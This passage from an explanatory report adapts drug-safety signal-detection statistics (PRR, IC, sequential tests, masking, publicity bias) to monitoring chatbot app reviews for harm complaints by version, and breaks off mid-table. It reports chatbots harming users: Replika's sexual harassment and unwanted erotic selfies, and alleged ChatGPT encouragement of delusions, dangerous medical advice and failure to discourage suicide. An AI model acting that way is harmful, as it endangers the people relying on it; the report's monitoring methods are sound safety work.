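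*Mining Patients' Narratives in Social Media for Pharmacovigilance* applied four signal-detection methods to patients' online posts, which, like app reviews, are written by laypeople. The PRR and ROR produced more signals than the two Bayesian methods, the BCPNN and the Gamma-Poisson Shrinker. The study did not assess which signals were correct, so it does not show whether the Bayesian methods were more accurate.

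### A thousand comparisons at once

A team that tracks 20 kinds of complaint across 50 versions makes 1,000 comparisons. If each comparison has a 2.5% chance of a false alert, the nominal rate for the lower end of a 95% interval, the team can expect about 25 false alerts even if no version differs from the others.

The actual number depends on the rule and on how many complaints there are. Suppose each of the 50 versions has 2,000 reviews, and 0.44 percent of reviews are harm complaints, spread evenly over the 20 kinds. Each cell then has an expected count of 0.44.

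| Rule for an alert | Complaints needed in a cell | Chance alerts in 1,000 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Lower end of PRR interval above 1, no minimum | 2 | About 70 |
| The same, with at least 3 complaints | 3 | About 10 |
| IC025 above 0 | 4 | About 1 |
| Lower end of PRR interval above 1, at least 5 complaints | 5 | About 0.1 |

The IC does well here because it shrinks small counts strongly. But if the app had ten times as many reviews, the expected count in each cell would be 4.4, and the IC rule would produce about 15 alerts by chance. Fusaroli and colleagues caution that shrinkage reduces false positives without formally controlling their number.

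The simplest formal control, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed error rate by the number of comparisons. This keeps the chance of even one false alert low, but it makes real harms harder to find. A cell with 4.4 expected complaints would need 16 observed complaints, instead of 10, to trigger an alert.

Controlling the false discovery rate, the average share of alerts that are false, is usually more practical for screening. A team can choose the rate it will tolerate. According to *Challenges and Opportunities of Real-World Data*, a plan for a study of multiple sclerosis drugs, the BCPNN can provide the probability that each signal reflects no real association. The Gamma-Poisson Shrinker provides a similar measure, the probability that a cell belongs to the ordinary group.

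The analyst uses these probabilities to rank the cells from least to most likely to be false alerts. Suppose the first five probabilities are 1, 3, 8, 19 and 30 percent. The average for the first four is 7.75 percent, and adding the fifth raises it to 12.2 percent. A team willing to accept 10 percent false alerts would therefore investigate the first four. The probabilities will be unreliable if the prior is poorly fitted.

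Some drug researchers try to avoid the problem by requiring several measures to agree. *Cardiac arrhythmias associated with S1PRMs* counts a signal only if the ROR, the PRR, the BCPNN and a version of the Gamma-Poisson Shrinker all exceed their thresholds. It presents this rule as a safeguard against multiple comparisons and applies no formal correction. The rule is strict, but all four measures use the same counts, so a chance cluster of complaints raises all of them. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among four independent studies.

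Teams can also narrow the list by seriousness and novelty. When Bate and colleagues applied the BCPNN to a quarterly update of the WHO database, 1,004 drug-event pairs passed the threshold. Of these, 307 involved potentially serious reactions, and 53 of those involved new drugs. Of the 53, 12 were missing from the reference sources they checked. A chatbot team could similarly start with the newest version, reviewing serious complaints that the developer has not acknowledged.

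### Looking at the data every day

Checking the same version repeatedly also produces false alerts. Complaint counts fluctuate, and each check is another chance that a random rise could trigger an alert. If an analyst tests accumulating data ten times at even intervals, with a 5 percent error rate each time, the chance of at least one false alert is about 19 percent. With 100 tests, it is about 37 percent. The chance rises more slowly than it would for independent tests because each test includes all the earlier reviews.

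Sequential tests set a higher threshold to allow for this. The maximized sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT) compares how well two explanations fit the data so far: that complaints are occurring at the expected rate, and that they are occurring at whatever higher rate fits best. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, give the formula. When *O* is greater than *E*, the logarithm of the ratio between the two likelihoods is

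LLR = *E* − *O* + *O* × ln(*O* / *E*).

Otherwise the LLR is zero. The expected count has to come from an established baseline, which here is the 0.4 percent share of complaints in the 38,000 earlier reviews. At that rate, version 8.2 should have eight complaints in 2,000 reviews. It has 24, which gives an LLR of 10.4. The small version has two complaints where 0.4 would be expected, which gives an LLR of 1.6.

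Before monitoring begins, the analyst chooses how long it will last, measured in expected complaints. For a maximum of 10 expected complaints, or 2,500 reviews, the LLR must reach 3.47 to trigger an alert. A single test at the end would require only about 1.35, but the higher limit keeps the total chance of a false alert at 5 percent no matter how often the analyst checks the data. Version 8.2 is well above this limit. The small version would not trigger an alert even with a maximum of one expected complaint, for which the limit is 2.85.

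With the limit of 3.47, a single complaint in the first two reviews would trigger an alert. Kulldorff and Silva therefore studied the effect of requiring a minimum number of events before an alert. Requiring three events lowers the limit to 3.06, because it rules out very early false alerts. It also makes the test better, and sometimes quicker, at finding real increases. They suggest a minimum of three to six events.

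The length of monitoring has a larger effect. With a minimum of three and a maximum of 10 expected complaints, the test would detect a tripling of complaints 99 percent of the time, a doubling 73 percent of the time and a 50 percent increase 32 percent of the time. With a maximum of 100 expected complaints, which corresponds to 25,000 reviews, it would detect the 50 percent increase 98 percent of the time. A small app that releases a new version every two weeks may never collect that many reviews of one version.

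The 5 percent error rate applies to one kind of complaint in one version. A team that tests 20 kinds separately should still expect an average of one false alert per version, unless it chooses stricter limits.

### When the baseline is wrong

A sequential test controls only errors due to chance. In *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2022) studied health records of people who received the 2009 swine flu vaccine. They chose 93 outcomes that the vaccine should not affect, such as a bruised toe, to see how often the analysis would still find a link. When they compared vaccinated people with patients from the previous year, the errors varied widely and tended to make the vaccine look harmful. Correcting for this systematic error made a bigger difference than correcting for repeated looks at the data.

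Comparing a new app version with earlier ones is also a comparison with the past, so it is open to the same kind of error. A chatbot team could estimate the error from combinations of update and complaint that should be unrelated, such as complaints about bad medical advice after updates that only changed the app's colours. It would calculate a PRR for each, and then find the average *m* and standard deviation *t* of their natural logarithms. The corrected test statistic is

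*z* = (ln PRR − *m*) / √(*t*² + *s*²),

where *s* is the usual standard error. For version 8.2, *s* is 0.218, and without any correction *z* is 5.0. If the unrelated combinations had a typical PRR of 1.2 and *t* was 0.4, *z* would fall to 2.0. An increase this large would then occur in about 2 percent of harmless updates, instead of fewer than one in a million.

Schuemie and colleagues typically use 50 to 100 such controls, and few apps will have that many harmless updates with enough reviews. The method also assumes that the error for the update being tested resembles the errors for the controls, which the researchers admit is "a leap of faith". They consider it a smaller leap than assuming there is no error.

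### Borrowing from neighbouring versions

Another way to handle versions with few reviews is to use information from neighboring versions. Suppose six consecutive versions each have 100 reviews and two harm complaints. Each has an IC025 of −1.18, so none triggers an alert. Together they have 12 complaints where 2.64 would be expected, and the group's IC025 is 1.01, so pooling reveals a persistent problem that can't be detected in any single version.

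Haguinet and colleagues developed a more gradual form of pooling for drug reports, which borrows information across similar events for the same drug and gives more weight to events with closer meanings. They tested it on 69 drugs by comparing its alerts with later changes to the drugs' labels. The method found 57.0 percent of the labelled reactions, compared with 50.1 percent for the ordinary IC, and found them five months sooner on average. But it also produced more false alerts, and its combined score for missed reactions and false alerts was marginally worse, at 0.246 compared with 0.250.

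Borrowing data across versions is riskier because it assumes that a new version resembles the previous ones, which is what the monitoring is supposed to test. If an update suddenly makes the chatbot harmful, that version will look like an outlier, and the model will pull its estimate toward those of neighbouring harmless versions.

Haguinet and colleagues reduce the same kind of risk with a mixed prior. One part contains the borrowed information, and the other is vague and takes over when the new data conflict strongly with the borrowed part. The next table uses invented data to show how this could work for app versions. Earlier versions suggest an IC of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, but complaints about the new version are four times as common as expected. The mixed prior gives 80% of its weight to the borrowed part. Each entry is the lower end of the 95% interval for the IC, calculated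 with a normal approximation.

| Complaints so far | Vague prior only | Borrowed prior only | Mixed prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, with 1.25 expected | 0.61 (alert) | −0.20 (no alert) | −0.05 (no alert) |
| 10, with 2.5 expected | 1.03 (alert) | −0.04 (no alert) | 0.96 (alert) |

With ordinary borrowing, even ten complaints are not enough for an alert. With the mixed prior, ten are enough but five are not, although five would trigger an alert if the version were analyzed on its own.

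For sudden harms, it makes more sense to borrow information across similar complaints about the same version, which is also closer to what Haguinet and colleagues tested. If an update worsens a chatbot's medical advice, complaints that it advised stopping treatment and complaints that it recommended unsafe doses may rise together, and a rise in either makes a rise in the other more credible. Pooling across versions is better suited to finding slow or lasting problems, and the team can run it as a separate check alongside the ordinary IC for each new version.

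## Surges in complaints after a launch and after publicity

A surge of reviews distorts a comparison between versions only if it changes the share of reviews that are harm complaints. If harm complaints and other reviews rise by the same factor, that share stays the same. Launches and news stories can both change it, and the Bayesian methods don't correct for this because they guard only against random variation, and these changes are systematic.

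In an invented example, a version usually receives 1,000 reviews a week, of which four (0.4 percent) are harm complaints. The background share is also 0.4 percent. The chatbot does not change during the weeks below.

| What happens that week | Reviews | Harm complaints | Share | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 1,000 | 4 | 0.40% | 1.0 |
| A story about the app's popularity triples reviews of every kind | 3,000 | 12 | 0.40% | 1.0 |
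| A story about a harm triples harm complaints only | 1,008 | 12 | 1.19% | 3.0 |
| Fans defend the app and triple the other reviews | 2,992 | 4 | 0.13% | 0.3 |

One rule covers all four rows. If an event multiplies a version's harm complaints by *h* and its other reviews by *k*, it multiplies the ROR by exactly *h*/*k*, and the PRR by almost the same amount while complaints are rare. The analyst rarely knows *h* or *k*, but can often tell which is larger, or find a background in which they are equal.

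### The Weber effect

In 1984 J. C. P. Weber observed that British reports on a group of anti-inflammatory painkillers rose after a drug's launch, peaked around the end of the second year and then fell. In 2004 researchers found the same pattern for the same class of drugs in the FDA's database, and textbooks came to treat the "Weber effect" as a general rule about new medicines.

The rule has not held up well. *The Weber Effect* (Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues, 2014) counted 334,984 reports on 62 drugs that the FDA approved between 2006 and 2010. Reports typically increased for about nine months and then stayed roughly level. Of the 42 drugs with enough data to follow from the end of the second year to the end of the fourth, only six showed a significant decline. Four of the five authors worked for AdverseEvents, Inc., a company that sold analyses of FAERS data and so had an interest in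 showing that the data were sound. But other evidence supports the finding. None of 15 cancer drugs approved between 2004 and 2007 followed the classic curve, and *Diverging Safety Signals*, a study of European reports, found that only one of three drugs for spinal muscular atrophy did.

British policy may partly explain Weber's original curve. At the time, the UK's "black triangle" scheme called on prescribers to pay special attention to side effects during a drug's first two years, when the reports rose.

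Hoffman and colleagues had no figures on how many people took each drug. If the number of patients grew while the number of reports stayed level, each patient became less likely to generate a report. Sales figures exist for seven of the 15 cancer drugs, and for five of those, reports per thousand units sold fell in the second year.

Disproportionality depends less on the total number of reports than on the mix of reactions reported, which Hoffman and colleagues did not examine. They do quote a remark by Weber, which later summaries tend to omit, that the decline was in mild or trivial reactions, while reports of serious ones, such as perforated ulcers, stayed fairly constant from year to year. This would raise the share of serious reactions. Suppose a drug has 1,000 reports in its second year and 500 in its fourth, with 50 reports of perforated ulcers in each of those years. The share of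 ulcers doubles from 5 to 10 percent, although the drug is no more dangerous than before. The mix also changed in *Diverging Safety Signals*, where reports of the specific reactions studied peaked a year later than total reports for two of the three drugs.

### Comparing versions at the same age

Reviews of an app version may change over time as reports about a drug do, but over weeks instead of years. People notice a new layout, a crash or a missing button on the first day, while a user who gradually comes to depend on a chatbot, or who becomes ill after acting on bad medical advice, has no harm to report until later.

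Suppose, as an invented example, that every version of an app receives 1,000 reviews in its first week, with two harm complaints, and another 1,000 afterwards, with eight. Over its whole life a version therefore has 10 complaints in 2,000 reviews, or 0.5 percent. An analyst who checks a new version after one week and compares it with the complete record of the previous one will get these results:

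| New version after one week | Complaints in 1,000 reviews | PRR against the previous version's whole life | PRR against its first week |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change in harm | 2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Harm doubled | 4 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

When harm complaints arrive late, a new version that doubles the harm can look safer than the one before it, because complaints about the older version have had more time to accumulate. Comparing the versions at the same age corrects this. If harm complaints came early instead, perhaps because the heaviest users update first, every new version would set off a false alert.

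Matching ages removes the bias but leaves few complaints. The analyst can learn almost nothing from comparing four complaints with two. Pooling the first weeks of 20 earlier versions gives a background of 40 complaints in 20,000 reviews, but even then the interval for the PRR of 2.0 runs from 0.72 to 5.6. The analyst has to wait for the later reviews, because once the new version has all 2,000 of its reviews, 20 of them complaints, the interval against those 20 versions is 1.27 to 3.2.

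For a version of intermediate age, the expected count should be calculated separately for reviews from each period after release, then added up. Suppose the new version has 1,000 reviews from its first week and 250 from later. At the usual shares, the first group should contain 1,000 × 0.2% = 2 complaints and the second 250 × 0.8% = 2, so the expected total is 4. If the harm has doubled, there will be 8 complaints, which gives the correct ratio of 2.0. Applying the lifetime share of 0.5% to all 1,250 reviews would give an expected count of 6.25 and a ratio of only 1.3. The age-adjusted expected count can be used directly in the formula for the IC.

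Ideally, the analyst would measure a version's age from the day each reviewer installed it, but reviews do not show that date. Time since release is a fair substitute when most users update automatically within a few days. In a slow staged rollout, people keep getting the version for the first time, so reviews of an old version look like those of a recent release. When the company changes the model on its servers, the analyst should count from the date of that change.

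### What publicity does to side-effect reports

Stimulated reporting means extra reports prompted by something other than extra harm. Besides warnings and media attention, Cutroneo and colleagues list active drug-safety projects among the causes. The related term notoriety bias applies to a particular drug and event. Ravindra Reddy, Viswam and colleagues studied 31 drugs with label changes or safety alerts in *Existence of Notoriety Bias in FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) Database*. They define notoriety bias as a greater likelihood that a case will be reported if the patient took something that people know or believe to cause the event. Notoriety raises *h* but not *k*, so it is more likely than stimulated reporting to distort a ratio of shares.

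The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine is the starkest example of a surge after publicity. Fusaroli and colleagues found that up to 1998, VigiBase held one report of autism with the vaccine, compared with an expected 0.03. After a fraudulent and since retracted paper claimed a link, VigiBase received 42 reports in 1999 alone, compared with an expected 0.4. By the usual approximation, IC025 for 1999 is about 5, meaning that reports were at least 30 times as frequent as expected. Few real side effects produce a result that strong, and the vaccine does not cause autism. The publicity also made autism disproportionately common in reports on other vaccines.

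In 2017, the New Zealand government's medicines agency moved 45,000 patients who took the antidepressant venlafaxine to a single generic brand. Newspapers ran stories about patients' complaints in early 2018, and the country's most-watched television news programme broadcast four items between September and November. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, found that side-effect reports to the national centre averaged 6 a month before any coverage and 79 a month around the television items. Between the newspaper and television coverage, reports returned to about their old level, which is hard to explain if the tablets themselves were responsible.

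MacKrill and colleagues compared side effects that the television items mentioned with side effects that the items did not mention. The monthly averages can be converted to shares of all side effects reported, a total that rose from 7 to 236 a month.

| Side effect | On television? | Before, per month | During, per month | Share before | Share during |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | Yes | 0.4 | 24 | 5.7% | 10.2% |
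| Dizziness | No | 0.2 | 7 | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| Irritability | No | 0.2 | 4.75 | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| Drug withdrawal syndrome | No | 0.4 | 4.25 | 5.7% | 1.8% |

Judging by the counts alone, every side effect seems to have become more common. Combined reports of the three side effects that television did not mention rose 20-fold. Reports of suicidal thoughts rose 60-fold, while reports of all other side effects combined rose about 32-fold, so *h*/*k* was about 1.9. The share of suicidal thoughts nearly doubled, while the shares of the three unmentioned side effects barely moved or fell. The rule predicts this direction of change, but the exact factor is not very reliable because the baseline has only two reports of suicidal thoughts in five months.

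MacKrill and colleagues attribute the surge to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect side effects notice ordinary symptoms, or develop new ones, and blame the medicine. Some patients may therefore have actually felt worse. Publicity about a chatbot could also change users' experiences, but by changing what they ask. After a story about a chatbot that tells people to stop their medication, curious users will ask it whether they should stop theirs. Even if the model has not changed, more people will see the bad answer, and some will write a review about it.

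Publicity can also inflate a link that is real. In the French database, the raw ROR for bone death in the jaw with bisphosphonates, a class of bone drugs, was 3,448. Under the strongest assumption about the effect of publicity, it fell to 87, which is still very high. Publicity around the time of an alert is therefore a reason to recalculate the ROR, but it is not enough to dismiss the alert.

### Why studies of drug warnings disagree

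Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014), in *Stimulated Reporting*, examined whether reports surged after FDA alerts on 100 drugs, as they had in dramatic cases like MMR. As a control, they gave drugs a sham alert date five quarters before the real one. Only 43 of the drugs had been on the market long enough for this. The paper's summary omits that detail, so the results appear to come from all 100.

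Among those 43 drugs, reports rose by at least 1 percent in the two quarters after 21 real alerts and 25 sham ones. They rose by 50 percent or more after seven of each. When the researchers counted only the side effect named in the alert, reports rose for 26 of 61 drug-event pairs after the real date and for 25 after the sham date. They concluded that FDA alerts do not substantially affect reporting in general, although a few clearly do. AdverseEvents, Inc. also paid for this study.

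The longer comparison, over four quarters, looks even more favourable but is hard to interpret because of its design. Reports of the named side effect rose for 30 of the 61 pairs after the real alert and for 49 after the sham. However, the four quarters after the sham date are also the four quarters before the real alert. If reports of a side effect were increasing that year, which may be why the FDA issued an alert, the sham date will appear to cause a rise, and reports after the real alert will be compared with an unusually high baseline. Sham dates also fall earlier in a drug's life, when its reports are often still growing. A monitoring team that uses sham dates for chatbot news should choose them at random from quiet periods and make sure the weeks compared around them don't overlap with those around the real dates.

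A later study of 16 FDA advisories from 2010 to 2015 compared reports of the named event in the year after each warning with those in the two years before. After four advisories, reports at least doubled and the increase was statistically significant, with RORs from 3.9 to 40.6. Reports did not change significantly after seven others. Some of the largest increases also involved many legal claims.

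These results conflict less than they seem to. MMR and venlafaxine are famous because their publicity was exceptional, whereas most FDA alerts get little attention, and an average over many alerts will hide the few that increase reporting. Hoffman and colleagues had no data on how much press coverage each alert received, so they could not separate the heavily publicized alerts from the rest. Studies also measure different things, and the total number of reports on a drug can stay flat while one side effect's share of them doubles. *Impact of safety alerts on measures of disproportionality in spontaneous reporting databases* (Pariente, Gregoire and colleagues, 2007) compared the ROR before and after four French alerts, and Hoffman and colleagues list it among the studies that found stimulated reporting.

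Experts also disagree about how much litigation affects safety signals. The effect can be large for a single drug: the docetaxel reports described earlier were no longer disproportionate after Fusaroli and colleagues removed a probable court case. Another study found that reports from lawyers did not meaningfully distort known signals for two drugs involved in prominent lawsuits. Two FDA officials replied that such reports can affect signal detection (Brennan, 2019, *FDA Officials Explain When Litigation Can Impact Drug Safety Signals*). The study and the officials can both be right, because results for two drugs do not establish a general rule.

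Someone analyzing chatbot reviews should therefore assume that most minor news about a company will have no detectable effect on the reviews, but that a rare, very prominent story may prompt enough of them to obscure other complaints. The drug literature contains no correction factor that would suit both cases.

### The Levothyrox reformulation

The closest parallel in medicine to an app update is a new formula for an old drug, because the same people keep taking what they think of as the same product. In March 2017, mannitol and citric acid replaced the lactose in the French thyroid medicine Levothyrox, while the active ingredient stayed the same. By the end of the year, patients had reported about 32,000 adverse effects, or 42 percent of all those France collects in a year, according to *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums* (Karapetiantz, Audeh and colleagues, 2024).

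The timing suggests that publicity played a large part in this. Roche, Robert and Salam (2022), in *AI-based Approach for Safety Signals Detection from Social Networks*, studied comments about the drug on the health forum Doctissimo. Media coverage began in July and grew in August. Mentions of adverse reactions on the forum began to climb in mid-August, five months after the change, peaked in early September and declined from October. The word "formula" appeared twice in the 2016 comments and 548 times in the 2017 comments, so patients had clearly learned to blame the change in formula.

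In 2017 the French health ministry also opened a website that made reporting simpler, according to *Patient involvement in pharmacovigilance*, and an easier form increases reports whether or not anyone is harmed. A delay before reports rise does not rule out a real effect, because patients would have started the new tablets as they refilled their prescriptions, and doctors usually wait six weeks after a change of thyroid medicine before measuring its effect on the blood.

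One team that reviewed patients' reports in Nice found no pharmacological explanation for the surge in complaints about the new tablets. New Zealand had a similar surge a decade earlier, after the manufacturer of the thyroid drug Eltroxin changed its inactive ingredients. Eltroxin had 14 side-effect reports in 30 years, then more than 1,400 in 18 months. *The Nocebo Effect* presents the case as an example of harm caused by expectation.

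Blood tests from the Netherlands complicate that explanation. When a shortage forced Dutch patients to change brands of the same hormone, reports of symptoms increased there too. Hormone levels were out of range in about 20 percent of patients who stayed on their old brand at the same dose. Among those who switched at an equivalent dose, between 24 and 63 percent showed signs of too high a dose, according to *Hypothyroidism*. The same article cites another study that found no change after a switch, so the effect probably depends on the brands. A wave of reports with an obvious trigger in the news can still reflect a real problem, which measurements made outside the reporting system can detect.

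A lack of publicity also distorts reports. In Israel, the makers of Eltroxin changed its composition in February 2011 without doctors becoming aware of it. Patients developed hormone problems, but doctors did not connect them with the tablets, and only some of the cases reached the health ministry, according to *Pharmacovigilance in Israel*. Analysts can connect app reviews with an update even when the reviewers don't know about it, because each review includes the app's version number. But an unannounced change on the company's servers does not change the version number, so analysts can miss the connection, as doctors did with Eltroxin.

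Karapetiantz and colleagues also collected about 2.1 million posts from French health forums and calculated PRRs comparing Levothyrox with other drugs. The PRR for tiredness was above 1 from January 2017 onwards, so the alert was present two months before the new formula was introduced. Tiredness is a symptom of the thyroid disease that the drug treats. Comparing the new formula with the old one would have removed this problem, as comparing two versions of one chatbot does. A separate test for sudden changes in the number of posts about the drug's side effects did detect a jump in August 2017, but it could reflect the tablets, newspaper coverage or both.

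### Reading the Replika curve

Namvarpour and colleagues plotted the percentage of Replika reviews that complained of sexual harassment in each month from September 2017 to October 2023, alongside changes to the app and outside events. The paper gives the peak as 2.97 percent in December 2023, which must be a misprint for December 2022. The data end in October 2023, and the paper's own timeline puts the peak in December 2022, when male avatars gained a new feature.

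The peak of 2.97 percent is too high to be chance. If the percentages are shares of all the reviews collected, the average over the whole period was 0.52 percent. In a month with the average number of reviews, about 2,100, the peak rate would mean about 62 complaints, compared with the usual 11.

| Date | Event | Harassment complaints |
|---|---|---|
| March–June 2020 | Replika starts using the language models GPT-2 and then GPT-3 | Increase |
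| By August 2021 | The company has replaced GPT-3 with its own version of GPT-2 | Further increase |
| September 2022 | Avatars can send selfies; erotic ones from female avatars only | Surge |
| December 2022 | Erotic selfies from male avatars | Peak, 2.97% |
| Early 2023 | Hostile press coverage; Italy's data protection authority acts; the company restricts sexual features | Marked fall |

Here, complaints rose with the selfie features, peaked just before the press coverage, according to the researchers, and fell after the company removed the behaviour people were complaining about. That fall is about as close to a dechallenge as published review data come. Complaints about unwanted photos, which the new features would be expected to cause, were especially common in the months before February 2023. If publicity had stimulated the reporting, complaints should have been low before the coverage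 and highest during it, as with Levothyrox.

The dates of the selfie features are somewhat uncertain because they come from a log that users compiled. Monthly figures are also too coarse to show whether the first complaints in December came before or after the first news stories, and daily counts would help. Elsewhere, the researchers describe the months before February as the period when Replika's behaviour was already making headlines.

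The fall could also have come from a surge of protest reviews, since many users wanted the erotic features and their removal was controversial. Suppose 4,000 protest reviews arrived in a month that would otherwise have had 2,000 reviews, 59 of them complaining of harassment. The share of harassment complaints would drop from 2.95 to 0.98 percent even if just as many people were harassed. Plotting the number of complaints alongside the share would show whether this happened, because protest reviews lower the share without changing the number.

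### Review campaigns, rating prompts and lawsuits

In a review campaign, people who share a grievance agree to post at about the same time. These campaigns are common enough in app stores that the analyst needs to log them. A campaign's effect on the PRR depends on what people write. Complaints about prices or a lost feature raise *k* and can hide a new harm, while complaints about the harm itself raise *h*, even though some of the people posting may never have experienced it.

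The coding rules already exclude some reviews prompted by publicity from the count of harm complaints. For example, "This app is killing teenagers, delete it" describes no incident, so coders don't count it as a harm complaint, but it stays in the total number of reviews. A campaign of such slogans would therefore lower the PRR. Reviews that retell a news story in the first person are a greater problem, because a coder cannot tell that the events happened to somebody else.

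A rating prompt, the box in which an app asks the user for a review, has a less obvious effect. Developers can choose when it appears, and a prompt that follows a long, friendly conversation will mostly collect praise. This raises *k* for as long as the prompt runs. A new prompt often arrives in an update, so it affects the version under examination but not earlier ones. The developer should record the date the prompt was introduced. Outsiders can look for a sudden jump in short five-star reviews.

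Lawsuits are useful for studying the effect of publicity because they have exact dates. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June (*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Tech Policy Press, 2026). The states allege, among other things, that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and failed to discourage suicide. Anyone who reads about the suits before reviewing ChatGPT has been told which harms to look for.

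The lawsuits came only a week after the launches of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 7 and 8 October. If complaints about medical advice rose in the second half of October, the new models and the lawsuits would both be plausible causes. Only the days from roughly 9 to 13 October had the new models but not the new lawsuits. In an invented example with 1,000 reviews a day, of which 0.4 percent usually report harm, those five days would bring 20 harm complaints, or 40 if the new models had doubled the harm. Compared with the earlier background of 152 complaints in 38,000 reviews, 40 complaints would give a PRR of 2.0, with an interval from 1.4 to 2.8, so five days could be enough to detect a doubling for a very popular app. With 100 reviews a day, even a doubling would produce only about four complaints, which is too few to detect it.

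### Separating publicity from harm

The first precaution is to keep a dated log of publicity alongside the log of model changes, and to fill it in before looking at the complaints, because afterwards it is too easy to find a news story that fits. Fusaroli and colleagues recommend comparing disproportionality over time with warnings and court cases, and note that a sudden shift can mean either a new problem or a reporting bias. The log should record the size of the publicity as well as its date. *Does Attorney Advertising Stimulate Adverse Event Reporting* (2020) offers a model for this. It compared 412,901 FAERS reports on 28 groups of drugs with the weekly and monthly volume of lawyers' advertising, Google searches, media coverage and FDA action. Search volume is free and would work well for chatbots.

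Weekly or daily figures then show whether complaints rose before or after the coverage. The coverage cannot have caused a rise that came before it, as Replika's seems to have done. It could have caused a later rise, although journalists also write about harms that are already growing.

A more powerful check compares the old and new versions in the same week. For example, a newspaper might report on a chatbot's dangerous advice shortly after an update. If the story prompts users of both versions equally to complain, *h*/*k* is the same in the foreground and the background and cancels out of the ratio.

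| | Reviews | Harm complaints | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, week before the story | 2,000 | 8 | 0.4% |
| Old version, week after the story | 1,500 | 18 | 1.2% |
| New version, week after the story | 3,000 | 36 | 1.2% |

The new version has a PRR of 3.0 against the old version's reviews from before the story, but 1.0 against the old version's reviews from the same week, so the update has probably changed nothing. If the update had also doubled the harm, the new version would have 72 complaints and a same-week PRR of 2.0, with an interval from 1.2 to 3.3.

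This check fails when the publicity does not reach both groups equally. A headline that blames "the latest update" will prompt more complaints from people who have the update than from people who don't. People who refuse the update because of the story will also stay on the old version, so its reviewers will be unusually aware of the alleged harm. For a change on the servers, the analyst has to compare the chatbot with its rivals instead. After the MMR scare, autism reports rose for other vaccines too. Similarly, if self-harm complaints rise for every chatbot in the week of a story about one of them, the story is a more likely cause than the change.

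The analyst can also look at kinds of complaint that the news did not mention. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, by Chung, Bernier and Hudon, reviewed 71 news articles on 36 cases. Suicide was the most common outcome, at 57 percent of the entries with complete information, and 72 percent of the articles concerned ChatGPT. The researchers searched only for psychiatric harms, so the review does not show how often the press covers bad medical advice or sexual messages. It does suggest that self-harm is the complaint category most exposed to notoriety and that ChatGPT is the most exposed product.

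Suppose an update makes a chatbot more likely to agree with whatever users say, and a week later a suicide case is in the news. Publicity could explain a rise in complaints about self-harm, but it would less easily explain why complaints that the chatbot approved unsafe doses make up a larger share of the total. The share is more useful than the count because the New Zealand reports show that even complaints about problems the news didn't mention can become 20 times as frequent while coverage lasts. This check is weaker if the update causes only the kind of harm in the news, and weaker still after events like the October 2026 lawsuits, whose allegations cover most of the serious categories.

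How long a surge lasts provides some further evidence of its cause. In New Zealand, reports returned to their old level within months of each round of coverage as attention faded, whereas a fault in the model lasts until someone fixes it. If the share of complaints stays high after searches for the story have dropped off, publicity becomes a poor explanation, but by then the chatbot may have been giving bad answers for weeks.

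If the team has been sending the chatbot the same test messages every day, it can find out more quickly by comparing the answers from before and after the update. This comparison corresponds to the Dutch blood tests. A newspaper story may change what people write in reviews, but it should not change how the model answers a fixed question about skipping tablets.

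## Comparisons distorted by other complaints and by the choice of reviews

Like publicity, a large number of reports on another product or event can change a PRR while the harm stays the same. These reports can hide a real disproportionality, which is known as masking. Fusaroli and colleagues give an example from VigiBase that involves rhabdomyolysis (a breakdown of muscle tissue that can damage the kidneys) and venlafaxine, the antidepressant in the New Zealand news stories.

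### How statins hid a side effect of venlafaxine

The FDA approved venlafaxine in 1993, but an ordinary comparison with the rest of VigiBase shows no excess of rhabdomyolysis until 2010. In 2003 there were 15 reports against 23 expected, so the drug looked slightly safer than average. The expected number was too high because it included reports of rhabdomyolysis with statins, cholesterol-lowering drugs that are a well-established cause of it. When the researchers removed those reports, the 2003 figures became 14 observed against 6 expected, which is enough for an alert seven years earlier.

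Statins still account for 43 percent of the rhabdomyolysis reports in VigiBase. Using all reports up to the end of 2024, removing those that name a statin raises venlafaxine's IC from 1.9 to 2.8, which means the observed count goes from about four times the expected count to about seven times. The observed count itself falls from 274 to 255, because 19 of the reports named both venlafaxine and a statin. Excluding those 19 cases does little harm to the analysis, since a statin could have caused the muscle damage.

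Maignen, Hauben and Dogné (2017), in *A mathematical framework to quantify the masking effect*, measure the effect with a masking ratio, the number by which the PRR is multiplied when the masking product is removed. For app versions, suppose one notorious version has *c*₁ harm complaints in *n*₁ reviews, and the rest of the background has *c*₂ in *n*₂. Then

masking ratio = (1 + *c*₁/*c*₂) / (1 + *n*₁/*n*₂).

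Suppose version 7.9 accounts for 100 of the 152 harm complaints in the invented background of 38,000 reviews, but only 4,000 of the reviews. The masking ratio is then (1 + 100/52) / (1 + 4,000/34,000), or 2.6. A new version with 8 harm complaints in 2,000 reviews has a PRR of 1.0 against the whole background, which does not trigger an alert. Excluding version 7.9 from the background raises the PRR to 2.6, with an interval from 1.2 to 5.5, which does trigger an alert.

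A product can also dominate a background simply because it has so many reports. *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* compared drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and methylphenidate made up 51.3 percent of the pool. The researchers repeated the analysis against reports on children taking any drug. Methylphenidate still had no strong signal, so masking did not explain its good result. If one version supplies half of an app's reviews, a comparison with rival apps can check for masking in the same way.

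### A login failure that hides a harm

Another event reported for the same product can also cause masking, and this is probably the greater danger for chatbots. Login failures were among the main complaints in the Character AI reviews that Munira and Manikonda studied, and a bad failure can produce thousands of reviews in a few days.

Suppose version 8.2, which has 24 harm complaints in 2,000 reviews, also locks many users out of their accounts, and 4,000 of them add reviews about the lockout. Apart from those 4,000, login complaints make up 1 percent of reviews for both this version and earlier ones.

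| Reviews counted | Version 8.2 | Earlier versions | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
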